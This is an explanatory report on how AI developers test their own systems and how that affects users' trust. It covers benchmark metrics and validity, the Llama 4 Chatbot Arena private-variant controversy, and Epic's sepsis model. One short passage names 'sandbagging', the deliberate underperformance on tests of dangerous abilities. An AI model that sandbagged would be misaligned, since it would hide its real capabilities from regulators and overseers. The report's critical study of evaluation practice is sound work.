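# AI systems tested by their own developers, and the trust of the people who use them

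## How an AI system is tested and who makes the choices

Companies and laboratories that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually publish figures on how well those systems perform, such as the share of exam questions a chatbot answers correctly or the share of sick patients a hospital's warning software identifies. Many of these figures come from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. Buyers, investors and regulators read the scores. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 100 studies of the shortcomings of benchmarks, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) note that the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

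The organisation that built an AI system often also designs the test. An evaluation is developer-designed if the developer, or a body it pays, chooses the tasks, the scoring, the comparison or what to report. Many of the people who have to act on the results are domain users, who use an AI system in a field they know, such as doctors, lawyers, programmers and mathematicians. They can often judge a single answer well, but a published percentage is harder to judge because it depends on decisions that it does not show.

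### From an ability to a number

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 specialists reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. The benchmarks came from papers at leading conferences. The reviewers' counts give an idea of how much room for choice each decision leaves.

Whoever designs a test must first choose which ability to measure. "Reasoning" and "harmlessness" can mean many things, and although 78 percent of the papers defined the ability they tested, nearly half of those definitions were contested. The designer must then choose tasks to represent that ability. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks, and 27 percent relied at least partly on material that was easy to get. If a benchmark reuses questions from a school mathematics competition that bans calculators, the questions will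 use numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score will not predict how well a model handles larger ones.

Each task also needs a correct answer or a judge. Benchmark makers often take both questions and answers from crowdworkers or public websites, and Eriksson and colleagues report that the resulting labels can be noisy and lack input from specialists. For some questions, such as whether a remark is offensive, no stable correct answer exists, so the benchmark's makers supply one.

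The same performance can look different depending on the metric, the rule that turns answers into a number. About 81 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used exact matching, which scores an answer as either right or wrong, for at least some tasks. About 21 percent gave partial credit on some tasks, and 17 percent used another language model as a judge.

Suppose a company builds a system to read hospital letters and list the medicines each patient takes. It tests the system on 100 letters, each naming five medicines. The system finds all five in 20 letters and four in each of the other 80. Its score is 20 percent if only complete lists count, and 84 percent (420 of 500) if each medicine counts separately. Both metrics are defensible. A pharmacist who wants to use the lists unchecked should look at the 20 percent, since four in five lists are missing a medicine. Someone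 who will check every list against the letter and only wants to save typing has good reason to prefer the 84 percent.

The baseline, the person, method or system used for comparison, can change the impression just as much. Suppose a hospital clerk reads the same letters, completes 60 lists and misses two medicines in each of the other 40. The clerk also finds 420 medicines.

| | Complete lists | Medicines found |
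|---|---|---|
| AI system | 20% | 84% |
| Clerk | 60% | 84% |

The company can now truthfully announce that its system finds as many medicines as a person does, without mentioning that the person finishes three times as many lists. Only about a third of the benchmarks in the review had a human baseline for comparison.

The next choices are the test conditions: the wording of the instructions (the prompt), the number of attempts, and tools such as a search engine or a drug database. If each attempt at a letter had an independent one-in-five chance of producing a complete list, allowing three attempts and counting the best would raise the score from 20 percent to about 49 percent, because $1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488$. Eriksson and colleagues cite evidence that small variations in a prompt's wording or formatting can also change results significantly. Scores also vary by chance. On 100 letters, a score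 of 20 percent has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way, yet only 16 percent of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

Finally, the developer decides what to publish. It can leave out unfavourable results, a practice called selective reporting, and withhold the details others would need to repeat the test. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of 24 prominent language-model benchmarks that found only four came with the scripts needed to replicate their results.

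### Whether the test measures the ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. When it is low, even a correctly calculated score can describe the wrong thing. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and it applies easily to claims about machine "reasoning".

Eriksson and colleagues describe a study of an image classifier that appeared to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. Most of the positive images showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and the classifier was relying on the tube. Performance fell by more than 20 percent once the researchers removed the images with drains. Doctors need help with patients who have not yet been treated, and the original score was close to worthless as a measure of how well the classifier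 would work for them.

The mismatch is harder to see in language models, and in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for it statistically by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing the rankings. Two reasoning benchmarks should rank models in much the same order, and a social bias benchmark should rank them in a different order. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly, while benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same capability. The accuracy score of BBQ, a well-known bias test, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. This score is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models, so a developer that publishes an improved BBQ figure may mostly be showing that its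 model has got better at reasoning.

Weak agreement between two safety benchmarks does not prove that either is invalid, because they may use the same word for different, sensible things. Poor construct validity is also not limited to companies' benchmarks. The benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed had all appeared in conference proceedings, almost every paper had a weakness somewhere, and only 53 percent offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

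### Leaked questions and Goodhart's law

Even a valid test stops working if the system has already seen the answers. The usual protection is a held-out set, which consists of test items that the developer does not have and so cannot fit the system to. This is difficult with language models because developers train them on vast amounts of internet text, and many benchmarks are freely available online. Test questions get into the training data, sometimes by accident, and the model can then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. A review by Eriksson and colleagues describes a check that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made in 2023 with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces if they dated from before 5 September 2021, but it solved none of the later ones. According to a 2024 study that the review also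 cites, developers had reported the overlap between training and test data for only 9 of 30 models.

A broader problem, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. This can happen without a leak or dishonesty. If the invented company paid its engineers by the number of medicines found, they could make the system list every drug name on the page, including drugs that the patient stopped taking years ago. The 84 percent figure would rise while the lists got worse. A held-out set would not catch this because the metric itself is flawed.

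In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts nearly all of these criticisms and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advised researchers to keep test sets locked away, but researchers put them online and competed over them for years. The field still progressed, and Hardt's explanation is that rankings hold up better across datasets than scores do. Models that did better on ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark that dominated the 2010s, tended to do better on other image datasets too. When researchers retrained the main designs of that era on a deliberately different and messier collection, the designs ranked in the same order. Their accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets.

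A reliable ranking is enough for a researcher choosing between two designs, but a doctor wants to know whether a system misses one case in ten or one in three, and such error rates transfer badly. For language models, the rankings are also in doubt. Developers expose their models to different amounts of test-like material, and *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), a paper from Hardt's department, starts from the finding that benchmarks of similar skills rank models in contradictory orders. Hardt proposes giving every model the same task-specific training just before the test to even out differences in preparation. That may restore a fair ranking, but the doctor would still lack a dependable error rate.

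### Who runs the test

A developer can test a system itself, pay a contractor to test it, or submit it to an organization that it neither pays nor controls. A contractor brings separate staff and perhaps better knowledge of the field. But depending on the contract, the developer may still set the scope, supply the version to be tested and keep an unwelcome report private, so a paid test still counts as developer-designed evaluation. In medicine, a well-established form of independent testing is external validation, in which people who did not build a system test it on new data.

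In practice, the categories mix. A company can run a university's benchmark, which sounds independent, but choose the prompts and the number of attempts itself. It helps to ask separately who wrote the questions, who ran the system and who could have stopped publication.

Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, want AI testing to work more like a university entrance examination, with secret questions, a sealed computing environment and a neutral host. They suggest hosts such as NIST, the United States standards agency, and MLCommons, an organisation that runs benchmarks. They have a stake in the argument because they are promoting their own platform, PeerBench, but they acknowledge the drawbacks. Secret tests cost money and slow researchers down. They also give a lot of power to whoever writes the questions, because outsiders cannot check them for bias. The paper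 proposes publishing each question once it is no longer in use.

Developers have good reasons to test their own systems. Only they have access to unreleased versions and to the training data. They can search that data directly for leakage, whereas outside auditors usually have only partial knowledge of what went into the model. Developers also know how their system works and where it is likely to break. An engineer who changes the training procedure needs to know quickly whether the change helped, and Eriksson and colleagues note that developers may run benchmarks regularly throughout development to get this feedback. Faults found at that stage can be fixed before the system reaches patients or clients.

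Wohnig and colleagues accept most of this. They would keep open tests for practice and use sealed ones for the scores that people cite. That seems about right, since none of the reasons for testing in-house would prevent a hospital from seeing figures besides the developer's before it buys.

Developers sometimes have a motive to seek low scores rather than high ones, such as when a strong result on a test of dangerous abilities would bring regulation. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance "sandbagging".

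### Trust, reliance and the maker's reputation

People use "trust" loosely for several things that don't always occur together. Most later work builds on a definition from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something important, whether or not the person can monitor or control it. They trace trust to three beliefs about the other party. Ability is competence in a particular area, so someone may trust a colleague with the accounts but not with an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, and people judge it partly by whether words match actions. People also differ in how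 readily they trust others in general.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour that the attitude guides without fully determining. For example, an operator may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted its automated navigation too much and failed to step in when it malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. People who trust automation too little reject systems that would have helped them, as some paper-mill operators did. An inflated test score encourages too much trust, but if users learn to discount every score, they become more likely to reject useful systems.

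Scholars disagree about whether anyone can trust software in the full sense. Mayer and colleagues designed their model for one individual trusting another, and their definition assumes that the trusted party seems to act with a will of its own. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) adapts the model's three beliefs to AI, basing benevolence on the purpose for which people made the system and integrity on how well its workings suit the user's goal. In *In AI We Trust* (2020), the philosopher Mark Ryan rejects the idea that people can trust AI. He argues that because AI has no emotions and cannot answer for its actions, what people call trust in it is only reliance, and that calling it trustworthy diverts responsibility from those who develop and use it.

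Trust in a system is different from trust in its maker. Beliefs about the system mainly concern its ability, such as whether it finds the medicines, while beliefs about the company concern its honesty and good will. A pharmacist might find the invented system useful every day and still think that the company hid the 20 percent. Mayer and colleagues cite older research on persuasion in which people with something to gain by lying came across as less trustworthy, and a company that tests its own product clearly has something to gain. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) describes "trust transfer", in which people carry their trust or distrust of a provider over to its technology.

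Some evidence from outside AI suggests that changing an evaluation can change trust in the people responsible for it. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, followed employees for 14 months and found that a more acceptable appraisal system raised their trust in top management through the three beliefs. The parallel is loose because those employees were being appraised themselves, whereas domain users watch a company appraise its own product.

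Users' trust in AI is difficult to measure. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers measure well-calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow an AI's predictions. That count can overstate or understate trust. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students called AI unreliable, especially at mathematics, but still relied on it heavily, in one case because nothing else was available at two in the morning. A hospital doctor whose employer has built an AI tool into the records software may have even less choice, so the number of doctors using such a tool is weak evidence that they trust it.

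## Benchmarks in launch announcements and Meta's Llama 4

Most people first see a new language model's benchmark scores in its developer's launch announcement. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, argue that these press releases and blog posts, more than peer-reviewed papers, now define the state of the art. They counted 231 different benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models that 11 large developers released in 2025.

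### Scores that few rivals share

Of those 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2 percent) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5 percent) appeared in only one release. Fewer than half of the announcements used the most popular benchmark, AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition. About a quarter used the tenth most popular.

When only one developer reports results on a benchmark, readers can compare its new model with its old one, but not with a rival's model unless the developer tested that too. In that case, the developer also chose the prompt and the number of attempts for the rival's model.

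The choice of benchmarks can mislead readers even if every score is correct. If two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks, small random differences might put each model ahead on ten. Each company could then publish only the ten that its own model won, and truthfully report first place on all of them. The two announcements would have no benchmark in common, so someone who read only the announcements couldn't tell that the models were equally good.

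Baack and colleagues can't show how often this happens, because they recorded what companies published and not what they left out. Some of the variation is legitimate, since their sample includes systems that generate images, audio and video as well as text, and these need different tests. New abilities also need new tests, and all 12 of the benchmarks for strategic planning date from 2025. The study also excludes model cards, the more technical documents that accompany many releases, so a buyer who reads them may find more benchmarks in common than the 63.2 percent suggests.

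Developers don't always describe the same benchmark in the same way. LiveCodeBench was designed to test programming, but only 53.7 percent of announcements presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence". Readers who want evidence of reasoning may therefore be looking at a programming score.

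Developers are also writing more of the tests themselves. In 36 cases, a company reported its own model's result on a benchmark it had wholly or partly created. OpenAI accounted for ten of these, and just over half date from 2025.

Published criticism seems to have had little effect on which tests companies advertise. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. It estimated that published research directly contradicted the official answers to about 29 percent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60 percent of the exam's mentions in launch announcements that year came after the review.

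### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

A leaderboard run by an outside group should avoid much of this, since every model takes the same test. The most influential has been Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as a project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later took the name LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operators convert the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from head-to-head results, much as chess ratings do. A 20-point lead means voters prefer the higher-scoring model about 53 percent of the time, excluding ties.

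In early April 2025 Meta released a family of models named Llama 4. One of them, Maverick, quickly rose to second place on the Arena. According to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, this confused users, who didn't find Maverick better than models ranked below it. A likely reason is that people had voted on a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", which Meta had entered instead of the one available to users.

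Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes the remark and his explanation that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. His explanation suggests that the substitution went beyond the Arena, although he did not say how much it changed any score.

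At the end of April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Maverick's entry was part of a much larger programme of private testing. They collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and traced 27 anonymous models to Meta, all in the run-up to the Llama 4 release. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks, for a total of 43. Google had ten on the main site. The abstract of the paper's NeurIPS 2025 conference version keeps the figure of 27 but attributes it to "one provider".

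A company can enter a private variant under an alias and learn its score. The public leaderboard lists only released models, so the company could test many variants, release the one that scored highest and leave the other scores unpublished.

Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They disclose in the paper that they began the study after concluding that the site was showing one of Cohere's models to voters too rarely.

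In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena denied that the rule was secret or that it favoured large companies. It said that it had published a policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It added that Cohere itself had tested nine since January, counting vision models. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and inferred that only some developers knew of the option. Both accounts can be true, because a rule that is open to everyone can still mostly benefit companies with dozens of variants to test.

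### The best of 27

Every Arena score contains some luck, because it comes from a limited number of votes. The standard error, written $\sigma$, is the typical size of that luck. Suppose a company enters $N$ variants that are all equally good, with a true score of $\beta$. The expected value of the highest observed score is then

$$E[\text{best score}] = \beta + c_N\,\sigma,$$

where $c_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). For $N = 27$ this number is almost exactly 2. If the standard error is 10 points, the best of the 27 will score about 20 points too high on average, although it is no better than the other 26.

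| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 22 |

Any one variant has about a 2 percent chance of scoring 20 or more points too high, but the chance that at least one of 27 does is about 46 percent.

To see the effect of picking the best score on the live site, Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a standard error of about ten is realistic. LMArena objected that the margins overlap and that the gap is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, and picking the best score takes advantage of such noise. A developer that entered one model twice and kept the higher score would have moved up several places without improving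 the model.

The operators estimate that private testing adds about 11 points to a score after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, and for evenly matched models it falls to about six points at 3,000 votes. The formula then gives a similar gain, with the best of 50 scoring about 14 points too high.

Singh and colleagues got much larger gains from a simulation, though one part of their paper reports about 100 points for ten variants and another reports about 50 points for 20. By the same formula, those gains would require the variants' scores to have standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points. Random variation in the votes is far smaller, so most of the simulated gain must come from real differences between the variants. Singh and colleagues assumed the size of those differences, and LMArena was right to object that the assumption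 wasn't based on the Arena's data.

Nobody outside Meta and the Arena knows the actual gain, because the private scores never became public. The 27 variants may have included models of different sizes, in which case fewer than 27 were candidates for the released Maverick.

### What fresh votes can and cannot remove

After the company releases the winning model, new visitors vote on it. Their votes are independent of the luck that got the model chosen, so a score based only on new votes is right on average, without the expected 20-point excess. If the operators pool old and new votes, the excess shrinks more slowly. A standard error of ten points corresponds to roughly 1,200 votes, so after another 2,000 the pooled score would still be about 7.5 points too high ($20 \times 1200/3200$).

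As a remedy, LMArena's operators set a rule for developers that test more than ten models in parallel. Under the May 2025 version of the *Leaderboard Policy*, the score is "provisional" in such cases until 2,000 fresh votes have come in after release.

A gain that comes from real differences in how much voters like the variants persists when new votes are collected. Suppose the true appeal of the 27 variants to Arena voters has a standard deviation of 15 points, and voting luck adds a standard error of 10. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of about 18 points ($\sqrt{15^2 + 10^2}$), and the best one is about 36 points above the average. On average, 11 of those points come from luck and 25 from real appeal. New votes will remove the 11 points of luck but leave the other 25, because the new voters share the tastes of the old ones.

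Singh and colleagues found some evidence that such differences occur. They entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, both of which had looked like good candidates in internal tests. One scored 1097 and the other 1059, and nine models ranked between them. The gap is a little over twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

LMArena regards a gain of this kind as the system working properly, since the site helps developers find their best model and the public gets a better product. Whether LMArena is right depends on construct validity, which here means how closely Arena voters' preferences match users' needs. The programmer Simon Willison points out in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do better there. A lawyer or doctor might give up both for a more accurate answer.

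A training experiment by Singh and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained versions of a model on different mixtures of data and tested each on ArenaHard, a set of prompts drawn from the Arena. Raising the share of Arena conversations in the mixture from zero to 70 percent increased the win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replied that the result doesn't carry over to a site where people vote, because ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as its judge. This objection limits what one can conclude about Arena scores, but it doesn't refute the finding that a model can get much better at Arena-style prompts without getting much better at other tasks.

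The problem with Maverick was simpler. If the company releases a different variant from the one voters liked, even the 25 points of real appeal belong to a product the public can't use.

Willison asked for a footnote beside each top-ranked model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and the scores of those it didn't release. That would let readers do the calculation above themselves. Singh and colleagues wanted the operators to publish every private score and to cap the number of variants tested at once, for instance at three. LMArena's May 2025 policy went less far. It still lets developers test several variants and see the results privately, although LMArena promises to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025.

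### Looking for tuning in the published scores

A pattern of tuning that extends beyond Llama 4 might leave traces across many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical model that can be used to look for such traces. Three of the five authors work at the research group Epoch AI. The other two work at Google DeepMind, which paid for the study and whose models are in the data.

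Their method gives each AI model $m$ a single capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent, not a standard error. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. These numbers were fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which puts models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

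A residual is the difference between a model's actual score on a benchmark and the score predicted from its results elsewhere. If a developer trains specifically for one famous benchmark, its models should score higher there than predicted. Some residuals do show a pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. The authors call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. The pattern need not be a result of gaming, since a company whose customers are mostly programmers has good reason to make its models good at programming.

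The predictions fit well on most benchmarks with plenty of data. Ho and colleagues report that the predictions account for an average of 71 percent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81 percent on those with more than 40. This is some evidence against large, uneven inflation, in which a company's models score well on a few advertised tests and poorly on the rest, although it is not a direct test for gaming.

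Inflation spread evenly across benchmarks would go unnoticed. Suppose a model should score 50 percent on a benchmark with a slope of 1, but tuning raises its score to 60 percent there and by an equivalent amount on every other benchmark. Its estimated capability would rise by about 0.41 units, and its residuals would not change. The same study estimates that the leading models improve by about 0.55 units a year, so the developer would appear to have made about nine months of progress.

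Missing scores are another weakness. The 1,324 scores cover fewer than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and an unflattering result that a company never published has no residual. Epoch AI's own test runs, which supply part of the data, help because no developer chose whether to report them. But with so many scores missing, a modest effect would be hard to tell from noise. The method also needs scores between 0 and 100 percent, so it doesn't suit Arena ratings and would not have caught Maverick.

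### A test whose maker came third

Developers sometimes publish tests on which a competitor wins. On 24 November 2026 Google DeepMind released a benchmark designed to measure how reliably models answer easy questions (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, *Humanity's First Exam*, 2026). One question is how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 prompts come in families of four closely related versions, and the main metric gives a model credit for a family only if it answers correctly across the versions and repeated attempts.

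A company advertising one of these models could have reported very different scores depending on the metric it chose. The top five of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single attempt and could solve every family with four tries, but they averaged 85.8 percent when the metric required consistency. Among the 12 models that the paper singles out for comparison, the weakest scored 18.6 percent on consistency, although all 12 came close to a perfect score with retries.

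Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4 percent. Another OpenAI model came second, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third.

The exam did a poor job of promoting Gemini, and the way Google's researchers selected the questions may even have put Google at a disadvantage. They kept a question only if at least one of five existing models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Two of those models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so weaknesses in Google's or Anthropic's models had more chances to get a question included than weaknesses in OpenAI's. If newer models share the weaknesses of older ones from the same company, this slightly favours OpenAI. The paper's results don't show whether that happened.

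A rival's victory is good evidence that the maker didn't rig the ranking, but Google still has some advantages. It chose to make reliability on simple tasks the subject of a public ranking, and it released only about a fifth of the prompts. The rest are hidden from OpenAI and Anthropic but not from Google, whose later models will be tested on questions that its own staff wrote. An outside host could remove that advantage.

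A company can also build several benchmarks and release only those whose results it finds acceptable, such as third place out of 18. Readers can't detect this selection from any single benchmark.

### How researchers and product teams use the scores

People who work with language models were sceptical of benchmark scores before Llama 4. In September 2024, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States for *More than Marketing?* (2024). The interviewees had used benchmarks in research, product development or policy, or had decided against using them. Nearly all of the uses they described were comparisons between models. Teams might decide against deploying a model because of a low score, but a high score alone didn't persuade them to deploy it.

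This asymmetry makes sense if scores are more likely to be inflated than deflated. A model that does badly even on a test its maker chose is probably weak, whereas a good result has several possible explanations. The interviews fit that reasoning, though participants complained mainly that the benchmark's task differed from the job they had in mind. Academics were more satisfied because they mostly needed to show progress over earlier methods. Product teams often built internal tests closer to their own use, but frequently found even these inadequate for a final decision.

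For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) held longer conversations with eight computer scientists, most of them doctoral students. They report that nearly all the participants showed "pragmatic skepticism", deeply distrusting leaderboard rankings but still using them as a rough guide. In the terms of the previous section, the participants relied on the rankings but trusted them very little. Their reliance was also weak, because seven of the eight said they chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues and other people they knew. One put the share of such advice at 90 percent.

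Eight people recruited through one Canadian university and their contacts can't represent a profession. Five of the eight had also known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand. The interviewer showed participants a summary of the main types, then asked how much they trusted leaderboards. Some of the distrust they reported may therefore be an opinion formed during the interview rather than a reaction to anything developers had done.

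Experience with the models is another source of doubt. Willison had been suspicious of the Arena before the paper appeared because it ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which he used every day, only 20th. The mismatch could reflect a faulty ranking or simply one programmer's needs. He was interested in an alternative proposed by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which was to look at usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that lets companies switch easily between models. Its customers use the models for real work and bear the consequences of a poor choice, so a developer can't win them over with a variant that it never releases. However, usage depends on price as well as quality, and Willison noted that one very large customer could skew the whole ranking.

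None of this shows that the Llama 4 affair lowered trust in benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues finished their interviews about six months before it, and neither interview study compared the same people before and after. When asked to choose, all eight computer scientists in the 2026 study still preferred leaderboards based on human votes to those based on fixed sets of questions. Meta had entered its special version of Maverick on a leaderboard of the first type.

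## Two hospital products: a sepsis alert and a note summariser

Doctors can't easily check hospital software for themselves, whereas a programmer who doubts a leaderboard can compare two models in an afternoon. When a warning system misses a patient, no alert appears, and few doctors see enough cases to estimate how often that happens. They have to depend on published figures, which often come from the company that sells the software.

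### What an AUC of 0.63 means on a ward

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, and patients who get antibiotics and fluids early are more likely to survive. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Several times an hour, the model uses the data in a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, and it alerts staff if the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses.

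Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. AUC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of sepsis patients who would trigger an alert against the share of other patients who would, at every possible threshold. The area is easier to grasp as a probability. If someone picks one patient with sepsis and one without at random, the AUC is the chance that the sepsis patient has the higher score (a tie counts as half):

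$$\text{AUC} = P(S_{\text{sepsis}} > S_{\text{no sepsis}}).$$

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.63, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

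An AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't describe the alerts that staff receive. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis patients who trigger an alert at the chosen threshold, and specificity is the share of other patients who don't. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. All three can be calculated from the Michigan counts for alerts at a score of six or more.

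| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was 33 percent and specificity 83 percent. The model raised an alert in 18 percent of stays, and about one alert in eight was right (843 of 6,971).

So many alerts were wrong partly because sepsis is uncommon. If $p$ is the share of patients who develop it,

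$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1-\text{specificity})(1-p)} = \frac{0.33 \times 0.07}{0.33 \times 0.07 + 0.17 \times 0.93} \approx 0.13.$$

If 20 percent of patients had developed sepsis instead of 7 percent, about a third of the alerts would have been correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

Doctors were already treating most of the patients the model caught. Only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics promptly, and one alert in 38 might have changed a patient's care.

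### Predictions that come after the doctor's suspicion

The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures doesn't mean Epic miscalculated. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted Epic's analysis as correct on its own terms. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes and timed its onset differently, and he considered that definition "imprecise".

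Hospitals assign billing codes after the patient leaves. The codes tend to mark patients whose sepsis the staff recognised, so a test based on them can leave out the cases staff missed, where a warning would have helped most. The codes also don't record when sepsis began, so the test's designer has to decide how late a prediction can be and still count.

That decision can matter more than anything else about the test. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) scored Epic's model on 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, using different cut-off times.

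| Predictions that count | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before staff ordered a related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Every row describes the same model at the same hospital. In about 85 percent of sepsis cases, staff ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria. The model used antibiotics as an input, so a high score could simply reflect a decision a doctor had already made. The X-ray classifier that relied on chest drains had much the same fault.

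Some of the drop occurs simply because any model has less information early in a stay. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but none of the doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the shortage of early data affected both models equally, it accounts for more than half of the drop in Epic's. The cause made little difference to a doctor at Michigan, because Epic's model did no better than chance before anyone suspected sepsis.

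### Epic's reply and the revised model

Epic disputed the 2021 findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In response to the 2024 study, a spokesperson said that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had published evidence that it helped patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*.

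This is a good answer in principle, because a mediocre alert can still save a life if it makes a nurse take another look, and a study of old records can't detect that. But the evidence on clinical benefit is mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite work by Burgin and colleagues in which sepsis patients did not get antibiotics any sooner when their hospital used the model.

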